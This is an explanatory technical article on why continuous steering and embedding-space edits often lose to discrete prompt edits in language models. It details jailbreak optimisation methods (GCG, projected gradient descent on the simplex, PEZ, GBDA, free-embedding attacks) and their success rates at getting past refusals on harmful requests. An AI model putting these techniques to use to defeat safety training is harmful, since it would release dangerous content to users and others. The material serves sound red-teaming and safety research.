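# Why off-manifold continuous perturbations often lose to in-distribution discrete interventions in language models

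## What is being compared, and what does "off-manifold" mean?

An off-manifold perturbation of a language model is an edit that moves the model's internal vectors outside the range that ordinary text produces. People edit these vectors for two purposes. In red teaming, where testers try to make a model misbehave before someone else does, an edit may switch off the model's refusals. In behavioural control, an edit may make the model more honest or cheerful without retraining. Changing the input text is an older method for both purposes.

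The vector edit often loses to the text edit, although in theory it should win. Text affects a model only through the vectors it turns into, so a person who can set those vectors freely can do everything a prompt writer can, and much more. The reasons it loses depend on where each kind of edit enters the model and what the vectors there normally look like.

### From a sentence to a probability

A tokenizer splits the unfinished sentence "My train leaves on Wednesday at" into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Here each word is one token. The model then looks up a vector for each token, called the *token embedding*. In Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized open model from Meta used in many of these experiments, the embedding is a list of 4,096 numbers. The lookup ignores context, so "leaves" gets the same embedding in a sentence about trains as in one about trees. *Understanding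 Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) describes this limitation of static word vectors.

At every token position, the model keeps a vector called the *activation* (also called the residual stream). It starts as the token's embedding, and each of the 32 layers adds an update to it. Part of each layer brings in information from earlier positions, so halfway through the layers the vector at the final "at" can contain information about trains and Wednesdays. After the last layer, the model converts the final activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities, with some for "noon", some for "nine" and almost none for "purple". A sampling step picks one token and appends it to the text, and the computation runs again for the next token.

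A changed prompt enters at the start of this process. Someone writes "My night train leaves on Wednesday at" instead, and the model processes it as it would any other prompt. A resampled sentence also enters as tokens, but later. A researcher deletes a sentence the model has generated and lets the model generate another from the same context. The replacement is *on-policy* text, meaning text the model could plausibly have written at that point. Both edits need only black-box access, the ability to send and receive text.

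The other two edits need white-box access, the ability to read and change the model's internals. A free embedding replaces a token's looked-up vector, such as the one for "Wednesday", with 4,096 numbers that an optimiser can set freely. If the result is never converted back into tokens, this is an embedding-space attack. A *steering vector* is added to the activations higher up in the model. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) writes the operation as adding m·v to the activation, where v is a fixed direction and m, the steering factor, sets the strength. The most common choice of v is a difference of means, computed by running the model on two contrasting sets of prompts (requests it refuses and requests it answers, for instance), averaging each set's activations at some layer, and subtracting one average from the other. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra,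 Khashabi and Liu, 2026) defines steering as applying this shift at all token positions, in the prompt and in the reply, so each new token is computed from earlier activations that have already been shifted.

### Discrete is one thing, in-distribution another

Prompts and steering vectors differ in two respects. A prompt is made of discrete tokens, while a steering vector can take any size and direction. A prompt also usually resembles text from the model's training data, while a strong steering vector may produce activations unlike any that occurred in training. These differences are separate, though discussions often treat them as one. An intervention can be discrete or continuous and, in either case, can resemble what occurred in training or depart from it.

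| | In or near the distribution | Off the distribution |
|---|---|---|
| **Discrete (real tokens)** | Ordinary prompts; sentences resampled from the model itself | Optimised gibberish strings |
| **Continuous (free vectors)** | Small steering; steering that follows the shape of natural activations | Large steering; unconstrained embeddings |

A gibberish string comes from a search that chooses tokens only for their effect on the output. Anyone could type it because it consists of real tokens, but no person or model would ordinarily write it. Conversely, a vector edit (bottom left cell) can stay close to the vectors that text produces, either because it is small or because an extra step keeps it there.

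The usual comparison is between the top left cell and the bottom right. When a prompt beats a strong steering vector, we cannot tell from that result alone whether it won because it is discrete or because it is in-distribution. The bottom right case is not unusual. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, observe that a steering vector often has to be at least as long as the activation itself to have the desired effect.

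### The activation manifold as a working assumption

A vector of 4,096 numbers picked at random is almost always one that no sentence produces at a given layer. The *activation manifold* is the region that ordinary text does produce there, and researchers usually assume that it is curved and has far fewer dimensions than the space around it. In Xu and colleagues' formal version of this assumption, each layer has a low-dimensional set M, and when the model handles an input stably, the activation falls within a small distance ε of M with probability at least 1 − δ. An activation far from M is *off-manifold*. Xu and colleagues also assume that the rest of the model decodes an activation less reliably the further it lies from M.

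The word "far" matters in that definition. Mishra and colleagues use a stricter one, in which the manifold is the set of all activations that some prompt could produce. A model with a finite vocabulary and a finite context window accepts only finitely many prompts, so this set consists of isolated points, and adding almost any vector, however small, gives an activation outside it. The stricter definition therefore counts all steering as off-manifold, but it includes the activations from any gibberish prompt. It suits the question of whether some prompt exactly reproduces a steered activation. It doesn't help much in explaining why small pushes do little damage and large ones do a lot, which requires measuring distance from the activations that ordinary text produces.

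The region may not be a smooth surface, and evidence suggests that it isn't one for token embeddings. In *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) counted how many other embeddings lie within a growing radius of each token. On a smooth surface of low curvature, the count should grow at a rate fixed by the surface's dimension. In all four open models they tested, including GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the growth rate changed abruptly around many tokens, by more than chance would explain. They tested only the embedding lookup table, and activations could fit a smooth surface better.

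The best-studied case among activations is the days of the week. Averaging Llama 3.1 8B's activations for each day gives seven points that lie in calendar order around a ring. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) fitted a smooth closed curve through these points and steered along it at layer 28. The output probabilities moved steadily from one day to the next, as expected if the curve were part of the model's own geometry.

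Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, then tried the same thing at layer 2, which leaves the model far more computation to do after the push. This time the output barely changed near each day and changed fast in between. They also searched nearly 33,000 web excerpts ending in the name of a day for activations that fill the gaps. After subtracting the shift that each context gives to all seven days alike, they found seven clusters, each with a scatter of 0.23 ring radii, while neighbouring days were 0.90 radii apart. The gaps don't encode the time of day either. Moving an activation halfway towards the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally long push along a time-of-day direction outside the plane of the ring changed it by one to two hours.

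So a curve can pass through natural activations and still cross regions where text produces none. An activation can also be off the curve but within the distribution. Weekdays are among the concepts most likely to behave this way, since there are only seven of them; Gupta and colleagues leave continuous concepts such as colour for later work. "Manifold" is still a convenient word for wherever the natural activations are, but claims that depend on its smoothness need checking case by case.

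### Measuring the distance

The most direct measure is the distance to the nearest natural activation. Mishra and colleagues took a steered activation, ran the model with every vocabulary token at that position, and recorded how far each resulting activation was from the steered one. The closest match is at a distance of roughly zero for an unedited activation, but much farther away for a steered one. Since a single neighbour may be a fluke, *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) uses the distance to the k-th nearest. Both measures depend on the reference sample, so an activation from a rare but valid sentence can look remote because the sample contains nothing like it.

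*Mahalanobis distance* summarises the natural activations by their mean μ and covariance Σ, and scores a point x as

√((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)).

This distance is measured roughly in standard deviations, so a step counts as longer in a direction where natural activations vary little than in one where they vary a lot. *In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) uses it to limit steering strength. The method computes distances for prompts that already show the target behaviour, takes the 95th percentile as the edge of the distribution, and steers as strongly as possible without crossing that edge. It first compresses the activations to their main directions of variation, because distances in thousands of dimensions distinguish points poorly and estimating the density there would take far too many samples. As a result, the distance does not detect a push along one of the discarded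 directions.

Mahalanobis distance has a worse problem because it can be low for a point far from all the data. For example, if the seven days of the week lie at equal intervals on a circle of radius 1, their mean is the centre, where there is no data. The variance is ½ in every direction, so each day has a Mahalanobis distance of √2, about 1.41, while the centre has a distance of 0. Steering in a straight line from Monday to Thursday passes through a midpoint 0.22 from the centre, with a Mahalanobis distance of 0.31. Any limit that accepts the days also accepts this point, even though the nearest day is 0.81 away, almost as far as neighbouring days are from each other (0.87).

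Something like this happened in Llama 3.1 8B when Wurgaft and colleagues steered in straight lines between concept values. Probability jumped between values that are not neighbours, and in some tasks, unrelated tokens became more probable than any value of the concept near the midpoint of the line. The harm from steering in a straight line depends on how sharply the data bend. *Curveball Steering* (2026) reports tests on artificial surfaces with adjustable curvature, in which linear steering broke down once the curvature was high, and stronger pushes did more harm at a fixed curvature.

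Other measures compare whole sets of activations, say a thousand steered ones with a thousand natural ones. The *Fréchet distance* fits a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud to each set and compares the two clouds:

‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½).

Luo and colleagues used it to check a generator of artificial activations for a smaller Llama model. Two sets of real activations differed by 0.22, purely from sampling error, and their best generator scored 0.53. Reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds each activation from a small number of active features, scored 1.99. In Llama 8B the sampling error alone was 2.60, so scores can't be compared across models.

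The Fréchet distance uses only means and covariances, so a cloud that fills the hole in the ring has a Fréchet distance of zero from the ring if its mean and covariance match. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) effectively ran this test on real models in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*. They drew synthetic activations from a Gaussian with the mean and covariance of natural ones, then measured how much each vector's length grew over the following layers. At the layers where this worked best, a simple threshold on that growth separated synthetic from natural activations with scores of 0.965 to 0.997, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The later layers evidently respond to structure that means and covariances don't capture. Maximum mean discrepancy, which *Steering Large Reasoning Models towards Concise Reasoning via Flow Matching* (2026) reports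 alongside the Fréchet distance, avoids the Gaussian assumption.

For text, the standard measure is *perplexity*, which is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model assigns to each token given the ones before it. A perplexity of 10 means the model was about as uncertain as if it had faced ten equally likely tokens each time. Gibberish has high perplexity. Vogels and colleagues also use perplexity to judge the output of steered models, but it has a known flaw there, because text stuck in a loop becomes very easy to predict. For example, Luo and colleagues show a steered Llama repeating "the determination of the method" over and over, and a low perplexity would not mean that this output was good.

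None of these distances measures harm by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, found that three common ways of editing activations all move them away from the natural distribution. If the shift lies in a direction that later layers ignore, the output stays the same. The shift is more worrying if it activates a part of the network that natural inputs leave inactive. They demonstrated this with a network of three hidden units. Adding the difference of class means to an example of class B changes the output to class A, as intended, but for one of the two kinds of B example the whole effect comes from a unit that no natural input activates. Anyone looking only at the output would wrongly conclude that the edit had found how the network recognises A.

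### What it means to lose

A vector edit can lose to a text edit in three different senses, and it may lose in one while winning in another.

Steering can make a model's output less coherent. Xu and colleagues distinguish a model's preference for a concept from its utility, meaning its ability to produce a valid answer at all. Asked for a restaurant review, a model steered towards positivity might praise the food, or it might produce a jumble of words that includes "wonderful", which still shows the preference but is not a valid answer. Utility generally falls as the steering factor grows.

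An edit may fail to transfer to real text, meaning that it produces a behaviour no one has found a prompt for. This doesn't hinder an attacker who has the model's weights, but it matters a great deal if the edit was meant to show what users could do through a chat window.

A perturbation can lose by giving *less control for the same damage*, meaning that it produces less of the wanted behaviour than the discrete intervention at the same level of coherence. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) reports that steering often underperforms prompting. It attributes part of the gap to the way a prompt changes activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, a pattern that popular steering methods do not reproduce.

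This evidence best fits the thesis that distance from the distribution explains most of the loss of coherence and a good part of the loss of control, while discreteness itself matters mainly for transfer. Two results already point this way. Luo and colleagues used their generator to pull steered activations back towards natural ones, and fluency improved at the same strength of effect, even though the edit was still continuous. Heyman and Vandeputte trained a steering method to imitate what prompts do token by token, and it compared favourably with prompting on two of their benchmarks. Experiments that resample sentences test the same question in text. Discreteness matters for transfer because an activation can be very close to natural ones and still correspond to no string that anyone could type.

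## Why do solutions found in continuous space fail when turned back into tokens?

Turning a vector back into text is already difficult at the token embeddings, before any layer has run. Most of the evidence comes from red teaming, where testers search for a short string of tokens, called a suffix, to place after a fixed request p. The suffix x has L tokens, and the testers want it to make a chosen target text t₁ … t_T as likely as possible. They minimise the negative log-likelihood of the target:

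ℓ(x) = −Σᵢ log P(tᵢ | p, x, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁).

A loss of ℓ means the model produces the whole target with probability e^(−ℓ), so a loss of 0.1 corresponds to about 90% and a loss of 3 to about 5%. In a jailbreak, which is an attempt to get an answer that safety training should prevent, the target is usually the opening words of a compliant reply.

Llama 2, an older open model from Meta, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are about 10^90 possible 20-token suffixes, far too many to try. Gradients guide searches of this size elsewhere in machine learning, but they require an input that can change by small amounts, and tokens can't. A *continuous relaxation* lets the optimiser search over weighted mixtures of tokens, or over unconstrained vectors, instead.

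### Two relaxations and one gap

The model represents the token "Wednesday" as a row of 32,000 numbers, one for each token in the vocabulary, with a 1 in the position for "Wednesday" and zeros everywhere else. Multiplying this row by the embedding table gives the embedding for "Wednesday". The first relaxation allows any row of non-negative weights that add up to 1. For example, a row with 0.7 on "Wednesday" and 0.3 on "Thursday" mixes their embeddings in those proportions. These rows form the *probability simplex*, whose corners are the real tokens.

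The second relaxation uses free embeddings, which can go anywhere, while a mixture always lies somewhere between token embeddings.

Both relaxations include every real token as a special case, so the best continuous loss can't be worse than the best discrete one, and it is usually much better. The *discretisation gap* is the difference between the continuous loss and the loss after the solution is converted to tokens. An embedding-space attack doesn't have to close this gap because it feeds continuous vectors directly to the model.

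The gap between a continuous solution and the tokens it is converted to has two parts. The first is the difference between the best continuous solution and the best string of real tokens, which no rounding rule can reduce. The second is the difference between that best string and the one the method returned. The conversion causes only the second part. Experiments rarely separate the two because nobody knows which of the 10^90 possible strings is best.

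### Gradient descent on the simplex

*Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (Geisler, Wollschläger et al., 2024) uses the first relaxation and controls how far the search can move from the corners. The method repeats four operations, shown here for one position and a four-token vocabulary.

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every weight and move all the weights a little way downhill. The result is usually no longer a valid mixture. Suppose it is (0.9, 0.5, 0.1, −0.2).
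2. Replace the row with the closest point on the simplex. This means subtracting the same number from every weight and setting anything negative to zero, so that the total is 1. Here the number is 0.2, and the row becomes (0.7, 0.3, 0, 0). Two tokens have dropped out completely.
3. Limit how mixed the row can be. The measure is the Gini index, 1 − Σpᵢ², which is 0 at a corner and rises as the weight spreads out. The row (0.7, 0.3, 0, 0) has an index of 0.42. If the limit is 0.2, the method pushes the row away from the even mixture of its two remaining tokens until it reaches about (0.89, 0.11, 0, 0).
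4. Take the heaviest token at each position, run the model on that real string, and save the string if its loss is the lowest so far.

The search continues from the mixture, but its final answer is the best string saved in the fourth operation, so a mixture that rounds to a bad string never counts as a success.

In an example on Falcon 7B Instruct, these projections cut the candidates at each position from about 65,000 to about 10. Finding a better string could still take many iterations, and Geisler and colleagues conclude that effective real prompts are much harder to find than effective mixtures.

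The Gini limit may matter less than it seems. On Vicuna 7B, a chat model built on Llama, the mean loss was 0.085 without it and 0.078 with it, with standard errors of about 0.01. Geisler and colleagues attribute most of their improvement over the 2021 gradient-based distributional attack (GBDA) to the choice of relaxation. GBDA learns a probability distribution over tokens and feeds the model soft random samples from it. These samples can be close to real tokens even when the distribution is spread out, so nothing pushes the search to settle on one token.

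### Why the nearest token can be the wrong one

A free embedding has no weights to read a token from. The standard way back is *nearest-token projection*, which Maus, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Black Box Adversarial Prompting for Foundation Models*, define as

proj(e) = argmin over tokens t of ‖g(t) − e‖₂,

where g(t) is the embedding of token t. They projected every candidate before scoring it, and used optimisers that need only the score and no gradient. Each score in their search therefore belonged to a usable prompt. The gap appears when someone optimises the free embedding first and projects it only at the end.

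A small example shows how the projection can go wrong. Suppose the optimiser has found an embedding e* with a loss of 0.1. The slope is zero at a minimum, so for a short step d the loss grows with the square of the distance:

ℓ(e* + d) ≈ ℓ(e*) + ½ κ ‖d‖²,

where κ is the curvature in the direction of the step. The nearest token is 1.2 away, in a direction with curvature 4. Another token is 1.5 away, in a direction with curvature 0.2.

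| | Distance | Curvature | Loss | Probability of the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous optimum | 0 | – | 0.1 | 90% |
| Nearest token | 1.2 | 4 | 0.1 + ½ · 4 · 1.44 = 2.98 | 5% |
| Farther token | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 + ½ · 0.2 · 2.25 = 0.325 | 72% |

Nearest-token projection picks the first token, which ruins the solution. A token in the flat direction could be 5.4 away before it did as much harm. If the two tokens were the only ones available, 0.225 of the gap would be unavoidable, and the other 2.655 would come from choosing the nearer one.

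Errors at several positions add up. Suppose a suffix has 20 positions, and the best token the search finds at each one raises the loss by only 0.225. From a starting loss of 0.1, the total rises to 0.1 + 20 × 0.225 = 4.6, and the probability of the target falls to 1%. This sum treats the positions as independent, but in a real model they interact. Each layer combines information from different positions, so two errors can cancel or make each other worse. The best token for one position therefore depends on the tokens at the others, and a rule that rounds each position separately can't take this into account.

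The formula holds only near the optimum, and real tokens may be too far away for it to apply. If so, even the curvature predicts a token's loss poorly, and the only way to know the loss is to run the model on that token.

### Testing the projection on a reasoning model

In *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a free embedding that kept a reasoning model from finishing its answer when placed before a maths problem. When they projected it to the nearest token, the loss typically returned to roughly its level before training. They investigated why on R1-Llama, an 8-billion-parameter model, mostly with a single embedding.

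Zhang and colleagues trained two embeddings from different random seeds and moved in a straight line from one to the other. The loss stayed low near both ends, so each solution tolerated small changes. They then projected every point on the line to its nearest token. The loss after projection was high along the whole line, including at the two ends. They conclude that the distance to the nearest token often exceeds what the solution can tolerate. The result fits that explanation, but the line runs between two solutions, so it doesn't show how quickly the loss rises between a solution and a token.

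If the tolerance is too small, training with noise might widen it. Zhang and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the embedding at every training step, which favors solutions that still work when perturbed. Training converged even with noise of 0.2 per coordinate, ten times the spread of the values in the model's embedding table, but the loss after projection to tokens stayed high at every noise level.

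This is surprising at first because, in 4,096 dimensions, noise at that level has a length of about 13, while a typical token embedding, judging by the spread of its values, has a length of only about 1.3. One possible explanation is that random noise spreads over all 4,096 directions, most of which may hardly affect the output, while the step to a token goes in a single direction that may affect it strongly. Another is that training moved the embedding farther from the tokens, since noise of a fixed size disturbs a long vector relatively little. Zhang and colleagues suspected something like the second explanation, that leaving projection to the end had let the embedding drift too far from any usable token.

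So they projected during training as well, replacing the embedding with its nearest token at regular intervals and then resuming. The loss jumped at each projection and then came down again, but the jumps did not get smaller over time. Neither changing the distance measure nor reducing the number of dimensions first made any real difference. With ten embeddings instead of one, the loss recovered faster after each projection, but the jumps remained large.

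All these variants choose a token by its position in embedding space, without checking the token's loss. Nothing keeps the embedding close to a token between projections, so each projection works more like a restart of the search than a constraint on it.

The experiments with one embedding also leave open whether any single token could have worked. If none could, no rounding rule can remove any of the gap. Running the model on each of the roughly 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary would settle this, but checking every possible sequence of ten tokens is impossible.

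### Gradients as suggestions

The *greedy coordinate gradient* method (GCG), which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a relaxation only to choose which tokens to try. It starts from a string of real tokens and computes the gradient of the loss at each position's embedding. The dot product of this gradient with a candidate token's embedding estimates how the loss would change if that token took the position, up to a constant shared by all candidates. GCG shortlists promising tokens for each position, samples a batch of strings that each differ from the current one by a single token, runs the model on all of them, and moves to the one with the lowest loss. As *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) describes it, the gradient is used only to build the set of candidates, and GCG chooses among them by their true loss.

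The estimates can also be poor. *TAO-Attack* (2026) points out that a dot product mixes the direction of a step with its length. Suppose one token is a step of length 1 straight downhill, and another is a step of length 3 at 60 degrees to that direction. The estimated improvements are 1 and 3 × cos 60° = 1.5, so GCG ranks the second token higher, even though it also moves 2.6 units sideways, where the estimate ignores any curvature. A bad suggestion like this wastes one run of the model in GCG, but a method that chose tokens by the gradient without checking them would include it in the answer.

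*TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026) provides evidence of how much this check helps. It compared 14 optimisers under the same compute limit, using four open models and 15 harmful requests. HotFlip, an early method that makes the swap with the best gradient estimate without testing it, did significantly worse than every other optimiser.

RAL, another method in the comparison, replaces the gradient with random numbers but still checks the true loss. Its average rank was about 5 out of 14, statistically level with GCG at about 4.5. The gradient does have some value, since PAL, the version of the method that uses it, came first with an average rank of about 3. But removing the gradient hurts a search much less than removing the check.

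GCG measures every loss on a sequence of real tokens, so it has no discretisation gap in the usual sense. A smaller problem remains, because a tokenizer may split the same text into different tokens when someone types it in. Ben-Tov and Sharif therefore make GCG and several related methods discard candidates that don't produce the same tokens when decoded to text and tokenized again.

All this checking takes a lot of computation. Geisler and colleagues estimate that a discrete attack typically requires more than 100,000 calls to the model.

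### Do relaxations still lose?

In early 2024, discrete search seemed to work better than continuous relaxation for attacking language models. The usual reference was HarmBench, a red-teaming benchmark that Mazeika and colleagues published that year. Geisler and colleagues cite it for the finding that GCG, a discrete attack, was the most effective against robust models. They add that the older relaxations, GBDA and PEZ, had negligible success against models with safety training. PEZ, a 2023 method, keeps a free embedding but evaluates the model at the tokens nearest to it.

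They developed their own method in response to that record. On Vicuna 7B, it succeeded on 87% of requests within 60 seconds per prompt, compared with 83% for GCG and 40% for GBDA. On Vicuna and two versions of Falcon 7B, it matched GCG's results with as little as a tenth of the computation.

The comparison somewhat favoured the new method. Geisler and colleagues tuned their method and GBDA on half of the test prompts but describe no similar tuning for GCG. They also ran their method on 25 prompts at once and divided the time among them. Even so, a relaxation can clearly produce working strings on these models.

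Chacko, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models Using Regularized Relaxation*, made a similar claim for free embeddings. They added a penalty to the loss,

λ ‖e − ē‖²,

where ē is the average of all token embeddings and λ sets the strength of the pull. Most tokens lie fairly close to this average, so the penalty should keep the optimised embedding from wandering far away. In the example above, halving the distance to the nearest token would cut its extra loss from 2.88 to 0.72. Being near the average doesn't guarantee being near any one token, though, just as the centre of the ring of weekdays is not near any day.

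The experiments covered five models of about 7 billion parameters, with 200 harmful requests each. By the stricter success criterion, the new method succeeded on 31.5% of requests on Llama 2, compared with 10% for GCG, on 48% compared with 21% on Vicuna, and on 60.5% compared with 45% on Mistral. The two methods tied on Falcon and MPT. The new method was about 100 times faster.

Chacko and colleagues also projected the solutions of an existing embedding-space attack in the same way, and these succeeded on only 5% to 24.5% of requests, depending on the model. The pull towards the average explains only part of their method's advantage. With the pull switched off, their method still reached 26.5% on Llama 2, compared with 5% for the projected embedding-space attack, so most of the improvement there must have come from other changes to the optimiser. The pull mattered far more on Vicuna, where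 success fell to 17.5% without it.

Their results conflict with those of Geisler and colleagues on one point. When they implemented the simplex method themselves, it did worse than GCG on all five models, with only 7% success on Llama 2. But they gave every method 250 steps, which would take the simplex method about nine seconds at the speed Geisler and colleagues report. The original test gave it 60 seconds. One GCG step also tests a whole batch of strings but changes only one token, so a fair comparison needs to give each method the same amount of computation rather than the same number of steps.

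*Claudini* (2026) does this for 33 published methods. The task was to make a model output a sequence of random tokens, which tests the optimiser without involving the model's safety training. The results below are averages over five models (Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and Gemma 2 2B), and lower is better.

| Method | What it searches over | How it returns to tokens | Mean loss |
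|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Real tokens | Never leaves them | 4.43 |
| Simplex gradient descent | Token weights | Takes the heaviest token at each step, keeps the best string | 4.44 |
| GBDA | A distribution over tokens | Samples from the distribution | 11.01 |
| PEZ | Free embeddings | Projects to the nearest token at each step | 11.21 |
| Regularised relaxation | Free embeddings | Projects to the nearest token at the end | 16.48 |

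Simplex gradient descent matched GCG overall, with lower loss on Qwen and Llama 2 and higher loss on the other three models. This supports the claim by Geisler and colleagues about the method's strength, but not their claim that it needs a tenth of the compute. Both methods that rely on nearest-token projection did badly. One of them, PEZ, evaluates real tokens at every step, so evaluating them is evidently not enough. PEZ considers only the nearest token at each position, while GCG tests many alternatives and keeps the best.

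Regularised relaxation did poorly on random targets, which is surprising given its success in jailbreaking. *Claudini* warns that some methods lost useful parts when adapted to random targets, but regularised relaxation needed no adaptation, so this doesn't explain its result. The most likely reason is that a random sequence has to be reproduced token by token, while a jailbreak can work if the suffix pushes the model roughly towards compliance. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026) similarly notes that GBDA loses precision in the conversion to tokens and so has trouble forcing a specific opening.

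The older relaxations also trail on newer models. Ben-Tov and Sharif compared optimisers on Qwen3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 4 26B, and GBDA and PEZ ranked well below GCG and its main variants. The ranking agreed closely with how often the resulting strings worked as jailbreaks. They did not include simplex gradient descent, so the evidence that it keeps up with GCG comes from older models. They also did not tune the optimisers for each model, which could matter for GBDA and PEZ, since neither was designed for jailbreaking.

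The best results in *Claudini* came from a relaxation. *Claudini* used AI agents to write and test new optimisers, and the two best reached a mean loss of 1.85, far lower than the simplex method, GCG, or the best published method, a GCG variant at 3.23. One of the two builds on adaptive dense-to-sparse constrained optimisation (ADC), a 2024 relaxation that starts with broad mixtures of tokens and gradually narrows them. Unmodified, ADC scored 4.47, about the same as GCG. On Llama 2, the two new optimisers were no better than GCG.

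Relaxations may also need more careful tuning. When *Claudini* automatically tuned existing methods on Qwen, GCG's mean loss over the five models fell from 4.43 to 3.26. ADC also improved on Qwen but got worse on the other four models, and its mean loss rose from 4.47 to 6.03.

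## What do embedding-space attacks show about a model's safety?

Embedding-space attacks don't have to be converted back into tokens, and they are the main case in which a continuous edit outperforms a discrete one. Their success is easy to overinterpret, because an unconstrained vector may have effects that no typed prompt can produce.

### An attack that skips the tokens

Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, left the text of a harmful request unchanged and placed one or more free vectors after it. The model's weights stay frozen, so the vectors are all that changes. At each step, the optimiser computes how unlikely the model finds a compliant opening, the same loss ℓ as in a suffix search, and takes a signed gradient step:

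e ← e − α · sign(∇ℓ(e)).

The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient coordinate. A gradient of (0.8, −0.02, 0.1) becomes (1, −1, 1), so every coordinate moves by the same amount α, however steep or flat the loss is. The attack updates all the embedding vectors at once. Schwinn and colleagues set no limit on how far the vectors could move, because they wanted to see the model's worst behaviour.

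They tested the attack in February 2024 on 520 harmful requests. Llama 2 resisted it best. With 20 vectors trained separately for each request, the attack got past Llama 2's refusals on 68.5% of requests when they counted only the output at the first compliant opening, and on 100% when they counted any output checked during the optimisation. On the same two measures, a single vector reached 53.8% and 89.4% on Llama 2, and 93.7% and 99.4% on Vicuna. Mistral 7B and LlamaGuard gave similar figures to Vicuna, but these are weak evidence about safety training because this version of Mistral is a base model and LlamaGuard is a classifier that labels text as safe or unsafe.

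The scoring was lenient, since any output without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success and nobody checked whether the answer was correct. The model also continued its answer from the compliant opening, so some of the success may come from the opening itself.

A single embedding-space attack can work on many requests, and training one takes little compute. A vector that Schwinn and colleagues trained on 130 requests worked on 89.7% of the other 390 on Llama 2. Attacks trained separately for each request needed nine steps on average to get a compliant opening, which they estimate is 10,000 times faster than comparable discrete attacks. Fine-tuning Llama 2 to remove its refusals took 50 steps to reach 88.8% success, while a shared attack reached that rate after 30 steps and 93.6% after 90.

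The attack did not constrain the vectors to stay near real token embeddings, yet the replies stayed fluent. On all four models, perplexity was lower with the attack than without it. Repetition can also lower perplexity, and some of the published replies are repetitive, but others read normally. *Circumventing Safety Alignment in Large Language Models Through Embedding Space Toxicity Attenuation* (2025) also reports that five open models stayed fluent under a different method of editing embeddings.

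The attack probably preserves coherence because its loss favours vectors that still let the model produce a well-formed sentence. It also edits only a few positions, and every token of the reply gets its ordinary embedding, while steering shifts the activations at every position.

### Results on newer models

Dubey, Chatziafratis and colleagues ran the attack on six open models in *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations* (October 2026) and compared it with an improved version of GCG. They ran each of 100 harmful requests 20 times. The table gives the percentage of requests that got at least one harmful answer.

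| Model | No attack | Discrete attack | Embedding-space attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 44 | 58 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 13 | 78 | 95 |
| Phi-4 mini | 16 | 65 | 75 |
| GLM-4 9B | 56 | 77 | 88 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 97 | 92 | 100 |
| Mistral 7B | 99 | 95 | 70 |

The embedding-space attack averages 81% and the discrete attack 75.2%. This understates the difference, because SmolLM3 and Mistral comply with almost everything anyway. On the other four models, the averages are 79% and 66%. On Mistral, the embedding-space attack produced fewer harmful answers than the plain request, so an optimised vector can also reduce harmful answers.

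The 58% on Llama 3.1 is well below the 100% on Llama 2 in 2024. Newer safety training may explain some of the difference, but so may stricter scoring, since a language model judged every answer and Dubey and colleagues read each one it had marked as harmful. None of the six models has more than 9 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well the attack works on the much larger open models of 2026.

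Dubey and colleagues also added random, unoptimised noise to the embeddings of the request. With enough draws, every model gave a harmful answer to all 100 requests. Twenty draws were enough for five of the models, while a few requests to Qwen took up to 160. Meaningless and looping replies became more common as the noise grew, as expected when nothing selects for vectors the model can still use. But random noise contains no information about the answer, so any harmful detail in the replies must have come from the model.

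### Is the answer in the weights or in the vector?

An optimised vector, unlike random noise, can contain the answer. In *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained free vectors to make Llama models output random characters, which the models could not have memorised. One vector was enough to produce 150 characters, and ten were enough for over 400.

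An embedding of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each can hold 65,536 bits, far more than the 150 × log₂ 94 ≈ 983 bits in a string of 150 characters, each drawn from a set of 94. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) reports that a frozen model reproduced texts of up to 1,568 tokens from one trained vector.

An attack therefore proves little about a model's knowledge if its target text includes the answer. This is a particular problem in testing *machine unlearning*, which tries to remove specific knowledge from a trained model. Chen and colleagues used TOFU, a dataset of facts about invented authors, which a model can know only from being trained on them. They counted how many free vectors it took to extract each exact answer from versions of Llama 2. A version trained on the facts needed 2.95 on average, and versions then put through one of seven unlearning methods needed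 3.06 to 3.40. The original model needed 3.07, about as many as the others, even though it had never seen the facts.

Schwinn and colleagues avoided the problem in their unlearning experiments by using target openings that did not include the answer. They attacked a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned to forget Harry Potter, using 55 questions about the books. The original Llama 2 answered 34.5% correctly, and the unlearned version answered 3.6%. The best attack raised the unlearned version's score to 30.9%.

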